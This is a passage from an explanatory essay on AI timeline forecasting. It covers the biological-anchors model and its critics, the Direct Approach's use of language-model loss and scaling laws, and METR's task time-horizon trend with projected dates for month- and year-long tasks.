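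| Evolution | Training repeats the computation in all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history | About 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than the anchors suggest | Not specified | 10% |

The figures span 17 orders of magnitude, and the weights are Cotra's judgement. Biology supplies the candidates but not the odds on each.

### From computation to a year

The anchors are based on the training methods of 2020. To get a date, Cotra compared them with the computation a developer could afford in each later year, allowing for better methods. If 47% of her distribution lies below the affordable amount in 2050, the model gives a 47% chance of TAI by 2050.

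How much training a developer can afford depends on hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Davidson used the projection in Cotra's draft that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, which means about 33% more computation per dollar each year. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Her draft's high-end projection for spending was a $100 billion training run by 2036. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model when she wrote, had cost about $4.6 million to train, so spending would have to grow by about 87% a year to reach that level.

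Multiplying the three yearly growth factors (1.33 × 1.30 × 1.87) gives growth of about 3.2 times a year. At that rate, starting from the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, a developer could afford 10^31 FLOP in about 2035. If spending stays at $100 billion after 2036, growth drops to about 1.7 times a year, and the developer could afford 10^35 FLOP in about 2050 and 10^38 in about 2063.

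This is much cruder than Cotra's model, which puts a probability distribution on every input, but it shows why her median is about 2052. A requirement near the middle of the neural-network range becomes affordable around then. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, 10^35 FLOP would have cost about 1.5 million trillion dollars, close to Karnofsky's rough figure for training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks.

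The original distribution was very wide, with an 8% chance of TAI by 2030 and a 78% chance by 2100. Karnofsky notes that the report warned that its estimates were probably too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative for dates more than 50 years away.

### What language models contributed

This forecast used language models mainly as a source of numbers. It took the relationship between a model's size and the data it needs from scaling laws. To estimate parameters, Cotra needed to know how many times a second a transformative model would have to run. She based this partly on how fast people speak, read and type, assuming that a language-based model produces one fragment of text each time it runs.

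Cotra also used them as examples of what short-horizon training could do. By July 2020, programmers could use code-completion tools built on models like GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. She thought similar techniques could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of human labour by value, including customer service and the routine work of research assistants.

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. Epoch AI records the new forecast as a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, up from 8% and 47%. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative" and had become more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough to meet it. Much of this change was due to language models. She now explicitly considered a scaled-up successor to GPT-3 that could automate AI research, and thought that short-horizon training might be enough to produce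 it. The biological figures for the brain and evolution had not changed.

### How the models compare

In its 2023 review, Epoch AI set these two models beside three others and asked its staff how much they trusted each.

| Model | What it extrapolates | Chance by 2050 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Affordable training computation | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | Success rates of ambitious research | 11% | After 2100 | 28% |
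| Phase transitions | Past shifts to new modes of economic production | 8% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Insights-based model | The rate of major discoveries in AI | 8% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a human brain in detail | 25% | 2064 | 3% |

The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089. That date reflects the choice of weights as much as the evidence about AI, because one staff member gave the biological anchors 83% while another gave them 42%. The average of several judgement-based forecasts, including Cotra's revised one, had a median of 2045. Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were relying on information that none of the models contained, most likely recent progress in machine learning.

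The two leading models disagree so much because they use different evidence. Davidson assumes that nobody can tell how much work remains, whereas Cotra assumes that it can be measured in computation, a known quantity. Someone who rejects Cotra's assumption has little reason to accept her date.

### Does the brain constrain the forecast?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this method in a 2021 essay. He argued that the brain's computation does not constrain how people will build AI, because two designs can reach the same result in different ways, with no fixed ratio between the resources they use. The computation an AI needs depends on what its designers know. A new algorithm might cut the requirement by many orders of magnitude, while without the right algorithm even a vast amount might not be enough. If so, someone who doesn't know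 how to build AGI can't know how much computation training it will take, and taking a weighted average of several quantities doesn't help when none of them is relevant.

He also thought that biological estimates tend to put AGI about 30 years away whenever someone makes them. In an imagined exchange in *Bio Anchors*, the other side answers that Cotra's method would also have pointed to around 2050 if someone had applied it in earlier years. This answers the objection that the date keeps receding, but it doesn't show that 2050 is right.

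Karnofsky replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He accepted most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful, because an anchor can bound the date of transformative AI without identifying how anyone will build it. If crude trial and error on the scale of evolution would eventually produce a transformative model, then the year in which that method becomes affordable is a rough latest date, even if nobody ever uses it, because a better method could only bring the date forward.

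The bound holds only if computation is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's guide to the model describes this as the premise of the whole framework. Karnofsky himself points out that developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a model a huge number of attempts at the relevant task, and nobody knows how to do that for a task like founding a new branch of science.

Even if the bound holds, it supports only the broad conclusion that TAI is plausible this century. The median of 2052 depends on how Cotra's weights distribute probability between the lowest and highest anchors. Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens the median more than it weakens the claim Karnofsky was defending.

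Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes a later criticism by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, of how Cotra estimated the efficiency of machine-learning algorithms relative to the brain. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet the model starts counting algorithmic progress from 2020. At her assumed rate of 30% a year, a 20-year error in the starting point would change the computing requirement by a factor of about 190.

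### The anchors and actual training runs

Developers have now passed the lowest anchor, the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. That threshold is 100 times the lifetime figure and more than 300 times GPT-3's training computation. The neural-network anchors begin at 10^31 FLOP, which is 100,000 times higher than that threshold.

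The comparison should also account for better methods since 2020, because the anchors are based on that year's methods. If training has become three times as efficient each year, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is far above the lifetime anchor, even with a generous allowance for inefficient learning. Yet AI has not changed the world as the industrial revolution did, so the lifetime hypothesis looks wrong, at least for the training methods developers have used. Removing it barely changes the forecast, because Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight.

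Cotra's original projections failed by underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the projections with what happened, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Spending grew and hardware prices fell about as fast as Cotra projected. Training runs also became longer, which she had not modelled. Together, these changes made the computation used in the largest runs grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Algorithmic progress added another factor of about 3.0 a year, whereas she had assumed 1.3. In total, effective computation grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

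Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. That amount halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built.

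Later research found that algorithmic progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, and that the difference can be tenfold. Cotra used an easy task, matching AlexNet. On a logarithmic scale, that choice accounts for about two-thirds of her error. The rest comes from her downward adjustment, which was reasonable given what she knew but went in the wrong direction.

These results partly support both Cotra and Yudkowsky. More computation kept producing better models, as Cotra assumed. But nearly half of the growth in effective computation, again measured on a logarithmic scale, came from better algorithms, and no one could have predicted from biology how fast those would improve.

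The effect on the dates is large. The table repeats the earlier calculation from GPT-3, first with the original projections and then with growth by a factor of 10.7 each year throughout.

| Computation needed, with 2020 methods | Affordable under the original projections | If measured growth continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 2035 | 2027 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2050 | 2031 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2063 | 2034 |

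Faster growth makes every date earlier and narrows the range between them. The choice between the shortest and longest horizons shifted the date by 28 years under the original projections, but shifts it by seven with measured growth. A forecaster who expects the growth to continue can therefore be very unsure how much computation TAI needs and still be fairly confident that developers will have enough by the mid-2030s.

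The same correction has a different effect in Davidson's model, which used the same image-recognition data to convert between research and computation. If methods improve threefold each year, a doubling of research counts as about 11 doublings of computation rather than five. Each increase in computation then counts for less, and the chance of AGI by 2036 in that version falls from 7–13% to about 4–8%. Faster progress lowers the estimate because the model cannot represent getting closer to the goal.

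The new dates in the table also depend on a rate of growth that developers may not be able to sustain. Growth had not slowed in 2025, when the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled, according to Epoch AI. But if hardware prices keep falling at the rate Cotra projected, the training run that reaches 10^35 in 2031 would cost about $300 billion, and the one that reaches 10^38 in 2034 would cost more than $5 trillion.

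## Can a language model's prediction error be turned into a date?

Cotra's biological anchors used brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) tried to estimate it from language models instead. A model's loss, or average prediction error, falls predictably as developers add compute. If someone knew how low the loss has to be for a model to do a scientist's work, they could calculate the compute required and the year a developer could afford it. Epoch AI's version of this calculation gave a median of 2029. But two of its main inputs are guesses, and loss has become a worse guide to ability since developers started to rely on reinforcement learning.

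### Why text prediction might need general ability

People write down almost every kind of mental work they do. A program that predicts the next line of a proof, a legal judgment or a bug report does better if it can follow the reasoning. A contributor to *Where is human level on text prediction*, an online discussion, argued that language draws on logic, causal reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to learn all of these about as well as people have. Training on this one task could then replace training on many separate human tasks.

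GPT-3 made this look less speculative in 2020. It could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* compared the scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions with their loss. As loss fell, scores rose at similar rates on most kinds of task, though the tasks had little in common. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and a set of deliberately difficult inference questions.

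The *scaling hypothesis*, named by the writer Gwern Branwen, holds that larger networks, trained on more data with more compute, will keep becoming more capable and more general without a fundamentally new method. This is a claim about ability, but the quantity researchers could predict most precisely was loss.

### The scaling law

The best-known formula for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

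L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss per token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

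The two penalties together are the *reducible loss*. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did clearly better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

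If a developer always chooses the best split, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). With the 2022 exponents, that power is −0.155. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88, times as much compute.

But the 2022 fit was wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same equation. Their results differed from the original ones by far more than chance could explain. The original team had averaged the errors over its training runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed. The published exponents were also rounded too much.

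The 2022 equation had shown signs of a problem. It implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had used 20, in line with its two other methods. The equation's margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected equation agrees with the 20 that the team used.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
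|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 49 times |

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit to a different collection of web text. Both exponents are 0.353, so each halving takes 51 times as much compute. The lower figure, from the 2024 fit, is therefore probably closer to the truth. The difference compounds with each halving, so four halvings take about 60 million times as much compute under the 2022 fit and about 6 million times under the 2024 one.

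### Extrapolating perplexity

Before he worked on scaling laws, Matthew Barnett used a simpler method in his 2021 essay, *Forecasting progress in language models*, to estimate when models would predict English as well as anyone could. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated in the early 1950s that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of unpredictable information per character. Barnett used 0.6 bits as his main threshold and called a model that reached it "human-level".

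Researchers usually reported *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Shannon's 0.6 bits per character comes to 3.36 bits per word on a standard collection of news text, where words average 5.6 characters. That is a perplexity of about 10. GPT-3 scored 20.5, which is about 0.78 bits per character.

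Barnett gathered record scores on several benchmarks, drew a straight line through each series and calculated when the line would reach 0.6 bits. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, with one benchmark as late as 2034. He concluded that either the trends would break down soon or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two.

The straight line is hard to defend because, if it continued, it would pass through the entropy of English and eventually reach zero, where a model would predict every character of every text with certainty. Under the scaling law, loss only approaches E, and reaching it would take infinite compute. Barnett pointed this out himself in 2023, in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, and argued that what matters is how close to E is close enough.

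"Human-level" was also the wrong name for the threshold. Shannon's upper figure for the entropy of English came from asking people to guess the next character, which they do poorly. A model that matched the true entropy would predict text far better than any person, but that would not establish whether it could do a person's job.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu's answer, the Direct Approach, is based on how much text a judge must read to tell a model's writing from an expert's. They argued that if a judge can't tell the two apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model must be able to reason at that length about as well as the expert, because any consistent weakness would let the judge identify the model's writing.

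They began with an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the human and the model each are to write any sequence. The judge starts at 50:50 and reads one token at a time. If a token is twice as likely to come from the human as from the model, the odds that the human wrote the text double. The judge keeps a running total of the logarithms of these ratios and stops once the total is large enough.

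When a human wrote the text, the total grows with each token by the model's reducible loss, on average. This is because a model's loss on human text is the text's own unpredictability plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is the average evidence per token, and it equals the reducible loss if E accurately measures the text's unpredictability.

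A judge who wants to be 90% confident needs odds of 9 to 1, which is ln 9, or about 2.2 nats of evidence. If the reducible loss is 0.1 nats per token, that takes about 2.2/0.1 = 22 tokens, or roughly one sentence. The average is lower, about 18 tokens, because a judge who stops at 90% confidence will be wrong one time in ten. Halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens needed, so every doubling of the text over which a model can pass as human takes 88 or 49 times as much compute, depending on the fit.

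Human judges are much less efficient than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that people draw the same conclusions from the evidence but need more text to do so, by a constant multiple called the *slowdown factor*. If the factor is 50, a person needs 1,100 tokens where the ideal judge needs 22.

Barnett suggested a way to guess the factor from experience. Chinchilla's reducible loss under the 2022 fit is about 0.22 nats, so an ideal judge could distinguish its text from human writing after ten tokens. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could stay coherent for the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a factor of at least 10 but less than 50. An internal poll of Epoch AI's staff gave a median of 53, with most of the probability between 10 and 290. Barnett and Besiroglu also described an experiment to measure the factor, in which volunteers would reveal a text word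 by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source.

### From tokens to a year

The last choice is how long the text has to be. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses the scientific paper as its reference point, because Epoch's staff thought automating science was the most likely way for software to transform the world. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. The staff's guesses for the required length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which puts the middle of the distribution at about 21,000.

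The table shows the calculation for both lengths, using a slowdown factor of 53. The years are rough estimates based on effective compute growing from 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 by a factor of 10.7 a year, the rate measured in the previous section. The starting value is the product of two Epoch AI figures for 2023, $61 million for the largest training run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

| Text a human judge would need | Text an ideal judge would need | Reducible loss, nats per token | Compute with the 2022 fit | Compute with the 2024 fit |
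|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 106 tokens | 0.021 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP (2028) | 5 × 10^28 FLOP (2026) |
| 21,000 tokens | 400 tokens | 0.0055 | 1 × 10^34 FLOP (2032) | 8 × 10^31 FLOP (2029) |

Correcting the fit makes the requirement between 50 and 200 times smaller, but effective compute has grown so fast that this moves the date by only two or three years. The earliest date in the table is now. If the inputs behind that date are right, developers have about as much effective compute as they could need according to the method. But AI has not yet had an effect like the industrial revolution's, which makes the most optimistic inputs look doubtful. It doesn't refute the method, because the effects could take years to follow the ability.

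Barnett's central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with 10^40 as a hard upper limit. A reader of his post put 10^30 and 10^35 into a model by Davidson in which AI speeds up its own development, and got dates of 2029 and 2044.

Epoch AI's interactive model draws thousands of random values for every input and counts how often the available compute exceeds the requirement by each year. It gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The 10th percentile is 2025, the median is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. The tail is long because the model limits both algorithmic progress and spending on a training run, which can't outgrow the economy forever. At 2023 levels of world output, the spending cap is somewhere between about $16 billion and $1.7 trillion.

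Those results changed a lot in a short time. Another reader of Barnett's post found that the first version gave a median of about 2041. Epoch AI then revised several inputs, including by assuming faster growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. It said the output illustrates what happens if trends continue and isn't its staff's overall view of when TAI will arrive.

### Why the result is an upper bound

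Writing that nobody can tell from a scientist's would be enough to show that a model has a scientist's ability, but a model could have that ability without writing like a scientist. Programs can play chess or Go far better than any person in a style no expert would mistake for human. Training a model to copy people may also be an inefficient way to get good reasoning. The true requirement could therefore be far lower than the calculated one, and Barnett admitted that this might make the approach "fairly useless".

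Epoch AI believed the bound was probably a few orders of magnitude too high, so it moved every requirement two-sevenths of the way, on a logarithmic scale, towards 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. It chose that fraction by judgement rather than deriving it. The adjustment reduces the 10^34 FLOP in the table to about 3 × 10^31, which training runs would reach in 2029 at the growth rate used above. Epoch AI's published median is also 2029, but the match is partly luck because its model uses different growth rates.

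Without such an adjustment, the method can't give a median date for TAI. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) described the method's output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, and suggested making this more obvious. He otherwise liked the approach and found it elegant.

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett put the chance of TAI before 2043 at 47%, well below what the interactive model implies. When a reader objected that he was treating an upper bound as an overall forecast, he replied in the discussion of the paper that his personal distribution was centred on about 10^32 FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude, so his forecast relied heavily on his own judgement.

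The same is true of anyone who uses the model. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* varied the slowdown factor and the required length within ranges its authors found plausible, and some settings moved the median date decades later. No setting moved it earlier than 2025, because the model rules out dates that have already passed. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch AI's projections of spending and algorithmic progress with more cautious ones from a forecasting tournament. The model still implied TAI by 2070. The tournament's forecasters had put the chance of that below 20%, so they evidently did not believe the model's central assumption.

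### Does imitation show competence?

The assumption is that a model is as competent as an expert if its output is indistinguishable from the expert's. This is more plausible for some kinds of work than others. For example, a model can program if it writes long programs that resemble good programs in every respect, including whether they run. The product of programming is the text itself, and anyone can check it.

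A scientific paper reports work done outside the text, such as an experiment. A model could invent a plausible measurement, and a judge who sees only the paper couldn't know that nobody took it. A model that imitated the literature perfectly would therefore write papers that read like real ones and are often false. Barnett set this aside by imagining papers that are good and not fraudulent, but the loss doesn't measure whether they are. He agreed with a reader that science takes more than thinking well, and said he was really trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences. This concession matters because the bound then applies to a thinking ability, and TAI may need more than that.

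Training a model to imitate text can also make it perform below its ability. In his 2021 essay, Barnett gave the example of a text that opens by announcing a proof of a famous unsolved problem. Most such texts come from cranks, so the best prediction is a crank's proof, even if the model could produce a real one. Major discoveries are rare in the training data almost by definition. Barnett replied to this kind of objection that models already wrote new poems rather than merely repeating old ones. That is true, but writing a new poem falls far short of producing new science.

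The calculation for the ideal judge also relies on the assumptions that the statistics of language stay the same throughout and that evidence arrives at a steady average rate. Sempere thought a model might instead be almost perfect most of the time and occasionally make an obvious mistake, like an image generator that draws a hand with six fingers. He also doubted the slowdown factor, since people who are merely slow could notice their slowness and correct for it. Human judges probably misread some of the evidence as well, which would make them easier to fool, so a model could pass the test with less ability than the method implies.

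### Small differences in loss

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict, so two models could differ considerably in reasoning and still have nearly the same loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a decisive step in an argument, and that a better model assigns the correct token there a probability of 90%, where a weaker model assigns 10%. The better model's loss on those tokens is lower by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but its average loss is lower by only 0.0022 nats, about 1% of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

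The Direct Approach partly allows for this. If the difference is 0.0022 nats per token, an ideal judge would need about 1,000 tokens to notice it, so a model that has to pass for longer than that must also get the rare steps right. Tiny improvements therefore matter when the text is long. But the method gives no way to tell whether the last 0.01 nats consist of decisive steps or of trivia, such as which spelling an author prefers.

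Evidence on actual models is mixed. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe loss as smooth and easy to extrapolate but only weakly tied to the abilities developers care about, and note that two models with nearly identical loss can behave very differently on a task. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that average scores over many tasks can be predicted fairly well from scale. Scores on single tasks are much less predictable, and a steep rise in a task's score is hard to foresee from models that still do badly on it. Loss therefore works better for forecasting general progress than for dating a particular ability, which is what the Direct Approach needs it to do.

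### How far the equation can be stretched

Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Barnett's central range is 6 to 11 orders of magnitude higher. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight curvature in their results that a simple power law does not capture.

Newer work supports the equation more for its original purpose, choosing how to balance model size and data, than for long-range prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended balance holds up well when details of the analysis change. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether an equation fitted to small runs could predict the loss of larger ones. The equation described the original data well overall, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large runs grew.

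Small errors in the exponents have an enormous effect when extrapolating this far. Epoch AI's model gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. In the example of a 5,600-token paper, lowering both exponents by that amount and changing nothing else raises the compute requirement almost a million-fold. This overstates the real uncertainty, because A and B would also change to keep the curve close to the measured losses. The closer a model's loss has to get to E, the more the result also depends on the estimate of E, which nobody has observed directly.

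The Direct Approach also applies the equation to a different kind of text from the one it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues used general text, mostly from the internet, and both E and the exponents could be different for scientific papers. Barnett acknowledged that he had no better data and said he wouldn't put much trust in the 2022 fit, well before anyone had found the error in it.

### After reinforcement learning

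Since late 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which can improve a model's work without lowering its prediction error.

Reinforcement learning can even raise the loss. It favours any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, whether or not a person would have written it, so a model can become better at mathematics and worse at predicting human text. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses as an example, is an extreme case. It became superhuman by learning from the rules and its own games, with no human data. Its loss on human moves would have been a poor measure of how well it played.

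Extra computation after training can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its loss. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 20% of attempts. If it can make ten independent attempts and run each against a reliable test, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

Developers also no longer aim for the lowest loss possible on a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. This makes sense for a company that expects its model to answer millions of questions at length, but it means the relationship between training compute and loss is no longer the one the calculation assumes.

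The upper bound still holds if imitation would be sufficient, but it is less informative now that developers have found ways to make models more capable without making them better at imitation. The scaling hypothesis is also harder to test with loss alone. More compute may keep helping, but a growing share of the benefit comes from stages of development that the 2022 equation doesn't cover.

The method seems to have fallen out of use for dating TAI. Epoch AI switched off the interactive version in March 2024, the last change it lists, and now tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The papers from 2025 and 2026 show that researchers still study scaling laws closely, but mainly to plan training runs and predict their loss. Patel and colleagues do want to predict performance on real tasks, but they look for better proxies than loss.

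## What does the length of tasks that models complete imply?

Loss is a poor guide to the work a model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, instead compares models with people on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. On METR's software tasks, the longest 50% horizon rose from three and a half minutes in March 2023 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If that growth continues, models will reach a 50% horizon of one month on such tasks between early 2027 and early 2028. But their horizons on everyday work inside AI companies are much shorter, and METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well.

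### How METR measures a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies. A computer scores every task.

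To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as quickly as possible. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the time the successful attempts took. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no human time.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using software tools. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this curve to each model's results:

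P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* and β are numbers fitted for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success forms an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of *t*. METR gives each task less weight if it has many near-copies, so that one type of problem doesn't dominate the result.

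The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the same curve:

*p* horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and METR's results imply a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. On this curve, the chance of success is 82% for a one-hour task and 30% for a 48-hour task, but METR had no tasks long enough to check the second figure.

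According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone, and models usually finish those tasks several times faster than people. The task must also be a single piece of work, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task, not a 1,000-hour one.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

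Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, the earliest model, had a horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1.

The first five rows of the table come from that revision. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the interval for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

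| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
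| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the series starts. In the January revision, it was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The new tasks account for some of the apparent speed, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023. The revision lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but that their difficulty probably follows a slightly different pattern from that of the old ones.

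In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The program included a penalty for steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow and the strongest models' estimated horizons too long. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the January figures do not.

METR has since moved towards other tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks relevant to AI research, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report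 in *MIT Technology Review*, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

### Extrapolating to a month and a year

A full-time worker does about 167 hours of work a month and 2,000 a year. Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones therefore takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings, and going to year-long ones takes about 7. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time to reach each length, and so a projected date.

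The table starts in April 2026 with the 80% horizon at four hours, which is where *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, places Mythos Preview on METR's chart. A four-month doubling time is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

| Horizon to reach | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
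| Work-year, 50% success | December 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| Work-month, 80% success | July 2027 | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| Work-year, 80% success | June 2028 | March 2029 | January 2031 |

The date when models can complete work-month tasks with 50% success varies by a year depending on how fast task length is assumed to double. The date for work-year tasks varies by two years. Requiring 80% success adds two doublings, which take six to 13 months depending on the rate. Requiring a work-year instead of a work-month adds about three and a half doublings, or 10 to 23 months. Together, the choices of rate, success threshold and task length produce dates that span four years.

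The starting value matters less. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, every date at 50% success would be three to six months later. Even a tenfold overestimate would delay them by only 3.3 doublings, or ten months at the fastest rate and 21 at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues made the same point about errors in their own measurements. In early 2025, they expected the 50% horizon to reach one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, later than any date in the table's first row.

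METR's data doesn't establish what horizon would count as AGI. A forecaster might choose a month because many projects break down into pieces of about that length, or a year because founding a company or opening a new line of research can't be broken down so neatly. Either way, the tasks behind the curve are almost all about software, so the table gives dates for a level of skill in software work. Treating them as dates for AGI requires also assuming that models will reach a similar level in other kinds of work soon afterwards.

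### Exponential or faster?

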